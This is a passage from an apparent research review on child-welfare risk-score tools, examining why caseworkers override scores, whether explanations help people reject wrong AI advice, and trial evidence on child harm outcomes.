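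### Sound objections and guesses

All the caseworkers in Douglas County had three hours of training on the tool. The trainers told them that the score was based on past child-welfare referrals and public-benefits records, and did not use the current report. Even so, some did not know which records the score used, and some admitted they had not read the training materials.

Their main objection was correct. A child with a fresh injury would get the same score as an uninjured child from an identical family. The tool would also miss a divorce last month or a parent who had just stopped taking medication, if these appeared only in the new report.

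Other objections were guesses about which data the tool used. The teams could see parents' court records and tended to assume that the tool used them, but it did not. One caseworker, discussing a child hurt in an altercation with their mother, correctly said that the tool did not account for the injury, but wrongly believed that the family's criminal record had raised the score, which "would be a 1" without it. Another said a low score was due to the only history being a single drink-driving charge, which the tool did not use either. One team attributed a high score to "the alcohol", but the drinking was alleged in the new report and could not have raised the score unless earlier records also mentioned it.

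Some of these bad explanations probably accompanied good decisions. But a team that attributes a score of 19 to a parent's old convictions may not look for what actually produced it. The convictions contributed nothing to the score, so the cause must be something else in the family's history. A short list of the tool's data sources, kept beside the screen, would have ruled out several of these guesses, so the problem was partly a missing explanation.

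The developers trained the model on Denver-area records that left out Douglas County itself, another limitation that could have justified some doubt. Eiermann and colleagues do not include this among the objections they report.

### Telling expertise from rationalisation

To rationalise is to find reasons for a conclusion one has already reached, and it can feel just like expertise to the person doing it. In the transcripts, the teams objected that the score ignored the current report only when they disliked the score, which looks like rationalisation. If leaving out a new injury makes a score of 19 that opposes closing a case unreliable, it also makes a score of 2 that supports closing it unreliable. A kinder reading is that busy people see no point in disputing a score that would not change what they do.

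It also helps to ask how specific an objection is. "This score reflects a parent the child doesn't stay with overnight" is a claim about one family that somebody could check, while "Probably because of the alcohol" would fit many families. In one meeting a caseworker guessed that a score would be 8, heard that it was 15, asked whether the family had much history, and decided to "stick with 8". The caseworker may have been joking, but no score could change a view held that way.

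These clues do not show whether the teams made good decisions. To find out, researchers would need cases where they knew the score was wrong, so they could check whether workers overrode wrong scores more often than right ones. They could not reasonably give a child-protection hotline false scores on purpose, but a software fault in Allegheny County produced some.

For some time after the tool's launch in August 2016, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of its inputs. The displayed score was usually close to the correct one but sometimes far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared recalculated scores with what staff had seen and done. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. They investigated 66 percent of the referrals that the screen labeled mandatory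 to investigate, but 57 percent of those labeled mandatory by mistake.

This is good evidence that the overrides were not arbitrary, because staff who were just making excuses for ignoring the tool would have ignored right and wrong scores equally often. But a "right" score here is the one the tool would have given without the fault. Staff could look up the true records behind the false zeros, so they had information that the faulty tool lacked. This doesn't show that they had more information than a working tool would have had.

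Staff may not have noticed that any scores were wrong. Among referrals that should have carried the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. A screener who read the file carefully and never looked at the score would produce much the same pattern, so this looks more like independent judgement than error detection. Independent judgement is still useful, because a person who forms her own view will avoid following some wrong scores without knowing they are wrong.

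Caseworkers' later decisions give some support to the screeners' choices. After an investigation, a caseworker decides whether to open a case and provide services. Among investigated referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, caseworkers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, and for 15 percent of the rest. But the caseworkers may have relied on the same family histories as the screeners, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence. Nobody investigated the referrals that screeners closed, so the comparison cannot show how many children the screeners missed.

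Staff were much worse at resisting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Except in the highest band, they investigated referrals with inflated scores about as often as those with correct scores. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) suggest in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that underestimates may be easier to spot, or that staff may care more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit. If the second explanation is right, caution accounts for some of what looks like superior knowledge.

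### Experienced and newer staff

If workers depart from scores because they know better, the most experienced workers should depart from them most. Cheng and Chouldechova examined this in 28,736 Allegheny referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool arrived, with 16 junior screeners who had joined since then and 49 other staff, most of them temporary. They adjusted for the details of the allegation, the people involved, the supervisor and the month.

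For each extra point on the score, senior screeners were 0.8 percentage points more likely to recommend investigation, and junior screeners were 1.1 percentage points more likely. From the bottom of the scale to the top, this adds up to about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for junior ones. Experienced staff therefore followed the scores less closely, as the argument predicts, but the gap is modest.

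The temporary staff do not fit this pattern. They had the least regular practice, yet their decisions followed the score no more closely than those of the senior screeners. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that people may give a score less weight because they are confident in their own judgement or because they seldom use the tool, but could not test this.

Seniority didn't help with the software fault either. Where investigation was not mandatory, all three groups were about 14 or 15 points more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. If long experience helped people recognize a bad score, the increase should have been larger among senior screeners. Perhaps they had learned the job without a score and kept to their old habits.

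Senior screeners were also more likely than junior ones to recommend investigation for cases with the same score. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave senior screeners more complex cases, which may partly explain the difference. Cheng and Chouldechova did not assess whether anyone's decisions were good, so their figures are not evidence that senior staff were right to give scores less weight.

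The argument from long experience does not apply to new workers, and many agencies have few veterans. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, a study of risk assessment in Washington State, cites research that puts the average American child-welfare caseworker's time in the job at less than two years.

### When scores and case notes disagree

The same study gives more direct evidence of what numbers leave out. The Washington Assessment of Risk Model is a form on which caseworkers rate a family's risks from 0 to 5 during an investigation. It sends no alerts, but developers have since used ratings like these as data for algorithms. The study compared families' ratings with the caseworkers' ordinary notes about them, which earlier researchers had coded for risk in about 2,000 cases.

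| Risk | Share of cases where the notes described the risk but the form said "no risk" |
|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% |
| Economic hardship | 27.2% |
| No basic resources | 22.6% |
| Medical evidence of medical neglect | 3.7% |

The form also sometimes showed a higher risk than the notes did. When the notes indicated no risk from a child's inability to protect themselves, the rating on the form was still moderate or higher in 45 percent of cases.

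Caseworkers produced both the form and the notes, so a disagreement between them does not show that the form was wrong and the notes were right. The two records could also cover different things. A caseworker might rate sexual abuse as a high risk on the form because it had happened, and write in her notes that the child was in no continuing danger because the mother had acted to protect her. The form was meant to predict whether abuse would recur over the long term, while caseworkers concentrated on whether it was happening now. A worker who disregards a score because of that difference has a valid objection.

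The study also found that, among the ratings on the form, the one most strongly associated with overall risk was how well the parents cooperated with the agency. That rating is largely the caseworker's own impression, so a parent who dislikes her caseworker may be rated a higher risk. A model trained on such ratings would reproduce that impression in its scores. Someone who dismisses a score because they think the model lacks a caseworker's knowledge may be dismissing a previous caseworker's opinion.

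Giving a tool the case notes would not be a simple solution. Saxena, Moon and Guha (2023), in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, found that the notes contain information that standard risk factors miss, including changes over time and harm from the system itself, such as excessive surveillance of parents. But they warn that the notes have their own limitations and biases.

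Workers also differ from models in how they treat old facts, so a worker's risk estimate can differ from a model's even when both are based on the same facts. One worker in Allegheny County, quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". This may well be right about fairness or present danger, but it could be wrong about prediction, because an old prison term may still be associated with a higher chance that a child will be removed from the home.

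### Workload and blame

Working conditions explain some disregard better than workers' knowledge does. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a case study of child welfare, 16 participants (80 percent) said that constraints such as high caseloads kept them from using algorithms as intended. To complete one assessment properly, a caseworker had to interview foster parents, relatives and teachers. A caseworker without time for those interviews has good reason to doubt the result, whatever she thinks of algorithms. Lack of time can't explain much of the disregard in Douglas County, where the computer had usually calculated the score before the meeting and a team could read it in seconds.

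Blame is harder for workers to avoid. Saxena and Guha describe how agencies face public criticism both for harm to children they remove from home and for the deaths of children they failed to remove. A worker might therefore fear a mistake in either direction, but a high score gives her more reason to fear closing a case. If she closes one with a score of 19 and the child dies, people will ask about the score first. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to close a referral "because of the score". She has less reason to follow a low score, since she is unlikely to face an inquiry for visiting a family that turned out to be fine.

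Accountability should therefore make workers follow high scores and feel free to override low ones, regardless of which are more accurate. The Allegheny results fit this, since staff compensated for scores that were too low far more than for scores that were too high. The two changed decisions in Douglas County fit it too.

Workers do not always give in to this pressure. Douglas County teams closed referrals with scores of 19, and Allegheny staff did not investigate about a third of the referrals marked as mandatory on their screens. Douglas County teams decided by consensus, and an Allegheny screener needed a supervisor's approval to close a mandatory case. People may find it easier to go against a high score when someone else has agreed to the decision.

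## Whether explanations help people follow good alerts and reject bad ones

A list of the tool's data sources would have corrected some of the Douglas County caseworkers' guesses, but it might not have improved their decisions. If professionals disregard tools because they can't see what the output is based on, an explanation should lead them to follow more of a tool's right answers without following more of its wrong ones. If they disregard tools because most alerts are false, an explanation should help only when it shows which alerts are true. If they have information the tool doesn't use, learning what it leaves out may help them most.

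Experiments can test these predictions because researchers know which of the tool's answers are wrong and can separately measure how often people follow right answers and wrong ones. Most of these experiments involve advice rather than alerts. Participants see the tool's answer while making a decision they already had to make, so the results don't show whether an explanation would get a busy caseworker to open an alert she would otherwise delete.

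### Kinds of explanation

An explanation can give a user at least six kinds of information. In these invented examples, a child-protection call screener sees a score of 17 out of 20.

| Kind of explanation | What the screener might see |
|---|---|
| List of inputs | The score uses past referrals and jail records, but not today's report. |
| Factors that moved this score | Four referrals in two years raised it most, and the child's age lowered it. |
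| Similar past cases | Of 50 earlier families with similar histories, 14 had a child removed within two years. |
| Stated confidence | The tool is less certain than usual, because this family's file is short. |
| Known limits | The tool has no records from other counties, so it may score new arrivals too low. |
| Link to the evidence | A button opens the four earlier referral reports. |

Only the link lets the screener see the facts of the case for herself. The other kinds of explanation describe the tool or other families, and she has to work out what they mean for this family. Researchers have mostly studied explanations that list factors, according to *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025).

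### Reasons make wrong advice more persuasive too

In early studies, people made better decisions when a system explained its answers, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the systems were far more accurate than the people they advised. Anything that made people agree with the system more often would therefore have raised their scores. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the model's help. The model alone was right 87 percent of the time, so they would have done better by leaving the task to it.

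Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law-school admission test. The AI got 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the test questions right. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and stated confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases for the reviews or a short written argument for the test questions.

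When people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, they judged 89 percent of the beer reviews correctly, which was better than either the AI or unaided people did. When they also saw an explanation of the answer, they judged 88 percent correctly, and explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and test questions, explaining the AI's answer improved people's decisions when the answer was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

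An exception was book reviews, where people who saw explanations did about 5 percent better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that its mistakes on books were easy to spot, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, so they may have come to discount its advice. The researchers also tried explaining the runner-up answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve, because they still had to find the right answer themselves.

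Similar results have since come from work on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their explanations are of a different kind, because they commonly give details or an argument to support an answer and may not describe how the model reached it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared answers from a fictional model. They varied whether each answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They also made people more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question.

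A service could easily have a language model write a paragraph supporting every alert. On this evidence, staff would probably then accept more alerts, including more false ones.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to assess the prices of used cars with help from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications and was right 75 percent of the time. Participants who saw explanations followed 74.6 percent of the right advice, compared with 69.9 percent among those who did not. They overrode 37.7 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0 percent, but this difference was not statistically significant.

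These rates imply that explanations raised the share of correct decisions from about 62 to 65 percent. Most of that gain came from participants agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right. They could have reached 75 percent by accepting every recommendation.

The result would be different if most alerts were false. The invented screening tool described earlier raised 1,140 alerts, of which 160 were true. If explanations changed people's responses to those alerts by the same amounts, staff would act on about 8 more true alerts and 23 more false ones. That might be worthwhile to protect a child in danger, but it would add to the workload and would not mean that staff were judging alerts better.

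Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. When the conclusions agreed, people followed the advice more often, although the researchers had designed the study so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. When the conclusions conflicted, people's decisions did not change. A screener might make the same mistake with two risk scores that agree only because both draw on the same four referrals.

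More acceptance still helps when people are neglecting a good tool. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that explanations will do more good if a system gives them only when a user's trust is low. A service that tried this would need to know that the low trust was undeserved. In Illinois, where the agency's own director doubted that the software predicted much, a persuasive explanation could have made matters worse.

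### Seeing how a model works

Perhaps people need to see how the model works rather than an argument for its answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), with four experiments in which 3,800 people predicted New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions. Some saw only the prediction and the facts about the apartment, while others also saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, for example. The formula used either two facts or eight.

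People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. Yet they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact model without its formula, although following them more closely would have made them more accurate. In the first experiment, they said they were more confident in the model, but they did not rely on it more.

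The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who saw the model's formula could have seen that the bathrooms caused the error, but they corrected the price less than people who did not see the formula.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra figures had distracted people from the odd layout. In their fourth experiment, they told some participants in a note that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. The original finding depends heavily on one made-up apartment, although it recurred in two later experiments. Still, it counts against showing call screeners every weight in a model.

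There is less evidence on explanations that show similar past cases. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people predicted incomes. It reports that when the AI was right, people who saw examples did better than people with no AI help. When the AI was wrong, explanations based on factors tended to increase overreliance. Because the people who saw examples were compared with people who had no AI help, the improvement may have come from the AI's prediction and not from the examples.

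### Clinicians and biased models

Professionals might use explanations better than online participants, since they know what a sensible reason looks like. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be the cause. They diagnosed two patients without help and six with an AI model's predictions, which were systematically biased for three of the six. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations based on the X-ray images.

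| Help the clinicians received | Diagnostic accuracy compared with no help (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 2.9 points higher |
| Standard model with explanations | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased model with explanations | 9.1 points lower |

With the biased model, explanations reduced the loss in clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2.7 points of extra harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so explanations may still have helped. But even a 7.2-point benefit would have left clinicians less accurate than they were with no model.

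The explanations did show that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area had nothing to do with the diagnosis, set the prediction aside, and avoid being swayed by a figure she had already seen. The university's account doesn't show which of these steps failed.

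Other medical studies report only overall accuracy, or test only good advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with an explanation as well. The increase from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, and the overall figures don't show whether the surgeons rejected more of the AI's errors. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias.

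*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports the more encouraging result in its title, but its participants received only correct advice. Because agreeing was always right, an explanation that merely persuaded people would have improved accuracy as much as one that informed them.

### Results across many experiments

The largest relevant meta-analysis suggests that explanations make little difference on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Neither explanations nor stated confidence significantly affected their combined performance. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis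 that also found that explanations added no benefit once people had the AI's prediction.

The average effect of explanations can be close to zero even if they improve decisions when the advice is right and worsen them when it is wrong, as happened with the beer reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues also grouped very different explanations together, and say they had too few studies to tell whether explanations work better with some types of AI than with others. Their result is a good reason not to expect much from adding just any explanation, but it doesn't rule out that a particular kind helps.

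They did find a large difference depending on whether people or the AI were better at the task. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people were right on 81 percent of bird photographs and the AI on 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent.

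Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves. If so, the workers who most need a tool's help will often be the least able to tell when its explanation is wrong. This is a problem for agencies that hope to use explained scores to make up for inexperienced staff.

### Explanations that make errors easy to check

Some explanations help people reject wrong advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided.

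One experiment tested the idea with mazes. Participants had to choose the true exit from four, and an AI suggested one and was right 80 percent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path passed through a wall somewhere.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. Small mazes were easy enough to solve without it. In large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. They also chose the correct exit more often, although that analysis was exploratory.

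The form of the explanation also mattered. When the explanation showed the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation, because following the list was too much work. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw that version. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

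Vasconcelos and colleagues used a maze task, in which an explanation can prove whether the AI's answer is right. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall shows that the exit is right, and one that crosses a wall shows that the AI has made a mistake. An explanation of a child-protection score can't provide this kind of proof, because the score is a prediction.

Kim and colleagues' experiment with the fictional language model is closer to ordinary work. Participants relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones when given links to sources, though explanations increased reliance on right answers more. The argument from opacity predicts this pattern, which came from giving people a way to check the answer themselves.

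People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or when there was no explanation. But the contradictions arose naturally, in only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

Sources help only if they are accurate and people take notice of them. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which participants rarely clicked on the links. Their own study also used factual questions with known answers, whereas a link beside a risk score lets people check only the facts that went into the score. Those facts could still matter a good deal to a screener like the one in Allegheny County who asked what was behind a mother's four referrals.

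### Thinking first and knowing what the tool lacks

Changing when people see advice can also affect how they use it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. An AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, ask to see the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it. The paper calls these delays *cognitive forcing functions* because they give people time to think before the AI's answer influences them.

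| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to pause or think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

In *To Trust or to Think*, making people pause led them to accept fewer wrong suggestions from the AI, but they still did much worse on the meals it got wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was right about three-quarters of the meals, the figures imply that pausing lowered accuracy on those meals from about 72 percent to 67 percent, which mostly offset the gains on the others. Everyone who had the AI's help could also see an explanation, so the experiment tests the effect of pausing, not of explanations.

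Douglas County's teams also formed a view before they opened the score, and the score rarely changed it. Deciding first may protect people from a tool's errors, but it can also make their own mistakes harder to correct.

The apartment experiments give some further support for having people think first. In the third experiment, participants estimated all 12 prices before they learned that a model existed. Those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than people in the first two experiments had, though this compares different groups of people.

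Another approach is to tell people what information a model lacks. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment in which people were prompted to consider "unobservables" when making predictions. These are facts that may affect the outcome but that the model cannot use. The prompts changed how people combined these facts with the model's output, but did not necessarily improve their predictions.

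Frontline workers seem to need more than an understanding of what they know that a tool doesn't. A screener who learns that a score ignores today's report still doesn't know how much to adjust for that. Douglas County's teams had learned in training that the score left out the report, but they raised this only against scores they disliked.

The note about the odd apartment was more specific. It marked that particular case as unusual, so people knew where to direct their doubts. Software could produce similar notes for some families, since it can detect an unusual combination of inputs or a very short file. It can't flag a fact that is missing from its data, such as a new injury described in the call, so the screener has to spot that herself.

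### Which explanations improve judgement

The experiments support only part of the argument from opacity. Explanations often make people more likely to follow correct advice, as the argument predicts, but they usually don't help people reject wrong advice and sometimes make them more likely to follow it.

| What people saw | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
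| Factors or supporting reasons | Usually followed it more | Usually followed it as much or more | Bansal and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, Mishra and colleagues |
| The model's formula | Followed it no more closely | Corrected one large error less | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues |
| Image-based explanations of diagnoses | Slightly more accurate | No clear benefit | Jabbour and colleagues |
| A solution that was easy to check | Not measured separately | Followed it less in hard mazes | Vasconcelos and colleagues |
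| Links to sources | Followed it more | Followed it less | Kim and colleagues |
| A pause before explained advice | Probably did slightly worse | Followed it less | *To Trust or to Think* |
| Prompts about missing information | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Holstein and colleagues found no reliable overall gain |

Of the features in the table, only links to sources improved people's responses to both right and wrong advice, and that finding comes from a single experiment. Easily checked solutions clearly help when advice is wrong, but many professional judgements can't be checked that way. Stated confidence may be useful, since people who saw the AI's confidence in Bansal and colleagues' study outperformed both the AI and unaided people. But everyone who had the AI's help also saw its confidence, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from seeing it.

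The students who could check alarms in Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant experiment did well for much the same reason as the people who were given sources. An explanation of a tool's reasoning is most useful when it leads the user to something she can verify. A call screener, for example, could check the referral reports behind a score. We can only guess whether reading them would improve her decisions about real families, because these experiments used meals, mazes, prices and written patient cases.

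## Whether disregarding risk scores harms children

Several studies have tracked decisions about real families, and some followed the children afterwards. They offer a better test of the common worry that a caseworker who disregards a risk score leaves a child in danger. A team can disregard a score by never looking at it, or by looking at it and deciding otherwise. Only a team that looks may learn something from the score.

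### Why agreement with a score cannot measure its value

An agency can easily count how often staff decisions match a tool's scores, but it may be wrong to treat a low figure as a sign of failure. Even when every answer a tool gives is clearly right or wrong, a worker who agrees with it 65 percent of the time may be much more accurate than the tool or much less. Agreement is even harder to interpret for children's risk scores, because a high score is a prediction, not a recommendation to investigate.

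Suppose an agency has time to investigate only one of two families. The child in the first family has a 40 percent chance of serious harm, but a social worker already visits every week, so an investigation would reduce the chance only to 38 percent. The child in the second has a 15 percent chance, which an investigation would reduce to 5 percent. A perfect risk score would rank the first child higher, but investigating the second family would prevent five times as much harm on average. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, also distinguish a child's level of risk from the benefit of one more investigation.

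The law can also require staff to go against a score. In Colorado, where Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial, workers must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history with the agency. If a report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect, they should not investigate it, even if the child has a long history and therefore probably a high score.

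Agreement with a tool is also a poor guide if the tool predicts the wrong thing. The first version of the tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, estimated two risks for each child, removal from home and another report to the hotline. The screen showed the highest score among all the children in the report. If a report involved one child, who scored 8 for removal and 17 for another report, the screen would show 17. The county later dropped the prediction of another report because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, as its human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). A screener who had dismissed that 17 for much the same reason would have counted as disagreeing with the tool.

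De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that the county meant the score to help workers spot high-risk cases when the information from the call was insufficient or inconclusive, not to settle every case. Workers can therefore be expected to disagree with the score sometimes when a call is clear.

During Allegheny's software fault, staff were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrong score. A manager who counted every disagreement with the tool as a failure would have marked them down for rejecting its mistakes. In a later analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that decisions generally moved closer to the tool's assessments after its launch. They also found a slight tendency to follow the tool too readily where closing a case required a supervisor's approval, so more agreement in those cases meant more mistakes.

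Some of the scores in that analysis may have been correct when staff saw them, because people's roles in a case could change after the screener ran the tool. For example, an investigator might later identify a different perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such changes were less likely to affect scores much. A more important limit is that the study judged decisions against a recalculated score rather than what happened to the children. It shows that staff did not follow the tool blindly, but not whether children were safer as a result.

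### A trial in which scores helped without being followed

Grimon and Mills's trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. On weekday mornings, three or four teams of about five workers reviewed the new reports and decided which families to investigate. They chose about 30 percent.

The tool used several hundred facts, mostly about the family's earlier contact with child protection, to predict whether each child would be removed from home within two years. It did not use the new report. Its accuracy was fair. In a random pair of one child who was later removed and one who was not, the removed child had the higher predicted risk about 76 percent of the time.

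The trial randomly assigned each household either a score that teams could see or no score. Households kept their assignment if they were reported again, so with a few exceptions the comparison families had no score throughout the trial. After somebody read the new report aloud, the team opened the score and discussed the case until everyone agreed. Workers knew what data the tool used and what it predicted, but the screen did not show why a score was high or low.

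Teams wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the decisions for which they could see one. They may have looked at scores more often than this, because some teams probably looked without making a note, but the figure does not measure how often they followed the scores. Access to the scores did not lead teams to investigate more families overall or more families with high scores. Families with similar scores were about as likely to be investigated with the tool as without it.

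Hospital records from across the state suggested that the tool had helped, although it had failed when judged by agreement. In the months after their first report in the trial, children whose teams could see the score had about 13 injury admissions per 100 children, compared with about 17 per 100 in the comparison group.

| Hospital measure | Change when teams could see the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
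| Injury admissions | 21% lower | 0.068 |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions | 13% lower | 0.112 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 12% lower | 0.335 |
| Visits involving substance abuse or exposure | 44% lower | 0.063 |
| Visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment | 16% lower | 0.585 |
| Visits for assault or self-harm | 34% lower | 0.142 |
| Index combining all six | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |

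A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Only the combined index meets that standard, and only just. Grimon and Mills had registered the six separate measures before the trial, but not a formula for combining them. Other formulas gave similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.100. All six measures fell, which is mildly reassuring, but one hospital visit can count towards several of them, so they are not independent evidence.

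The estimated fall in injuries is uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent, and the first version of Grimon's *Better Together?* (2025) reported a fall of 29 percent. The trial is therefore better evidence that the tool reduced harm somewhat than that it reduced injuries by a fifth.

Total hospital visits did not fall significantly, and neither did low-priority visits, which worried parents could most easily have skipped. This suggests that families did not avoid hospitals after contact with the agency. Such avoidance would have made children look safer than they were.

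The tool had no significant effect on later reports to the hotline or on removals from home, which is harder to explain. The result for removals is weak evidence, because the study had only about a 20 percent chance (a power of 0.2) of detecting a 15 percent change. Grimon and Mills find the result for later reports more surprising. They suggest that reports are a poor measure of harm because their quality depends on who makes them. Reports from the police, which investigators confirm more often, fell by 12.5 percent, while those from schools rose by 7.6 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, so this explanation remains a reasonable guess.

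### How a score might help a team that goes its own way

If teams investigated no more families and did not favour those with high scores, a benefit must have had another cause. Grimon and Mills argue that teams chose better among families with similar scores.

Their main evidence comes from families that teams decided not to investigate. The trial assigned families at random, so children with and without scores should have been in equal danger at the start. Among the children whose cases teams closed, those with scores later suffered less harm, by 0.06 standard deviations on the combined index, though this estimate falls just short of statistical significance. The agency had not investigated any of these families, so its investigators could not have caused the difference. The most likely explanation is that teams with scores closed fewer cases in which children were in danger.

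The investigations support the same conclusion. Investigators found injuries on about 6 percent of the children they visited when teams had no score, and about 11 percent when teams had one. Investigators did not have the tool. They could have read the score in a team's notes, but Grimon and Mills heard of no investigator who did.

They think the score changed what teams paid attention to. Without it, workers had to piece together a family's history from scattered records during the meeting. The score summarized that history, which left more time to consider information the tool did not have, especially the new report. A team that saw a score of 17 and knew it was based on old records might ask what had changed since then.

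The teams' notes modestly support this idea. Teams with scores were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time and urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The reduction in harm was also concentrated in difficult cases, where a summary of the history should help most, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

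But these differences in wording are small, and they may not reflect a change in thinking. A worker who writes "prior reports" next to a score may only be describing the score. Even if attention did change, a random number or a reminder to check the family's history might have had the same effect, which Grimon and Mills acknowledge they cannot rule out. For 11 percent of the children assigned to have scores, workers tried to look up the score but could not see it because of a temporary fault. These children fared about as well as the comparison group, so looking for a score was apparently not enough to help, though seeing any number, even a random one, might have been.

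The explanation also requires investigations to be very effective. Harm fell by 0.06 standard deviations among closed cases, which made up about 70 percent of the sample. If better choices explain that fall, they moved about 0.04 standard deviations of expected harm, averaged over all the children, into the investigated group. Harm among all the children fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Taken literally, these figures imply that investigations and the services that followed prevented all of the harm moved into that group, which seems optimistic. Both figures are imprecise, so a smaller true benefit and less effective investigations would also fit the data.

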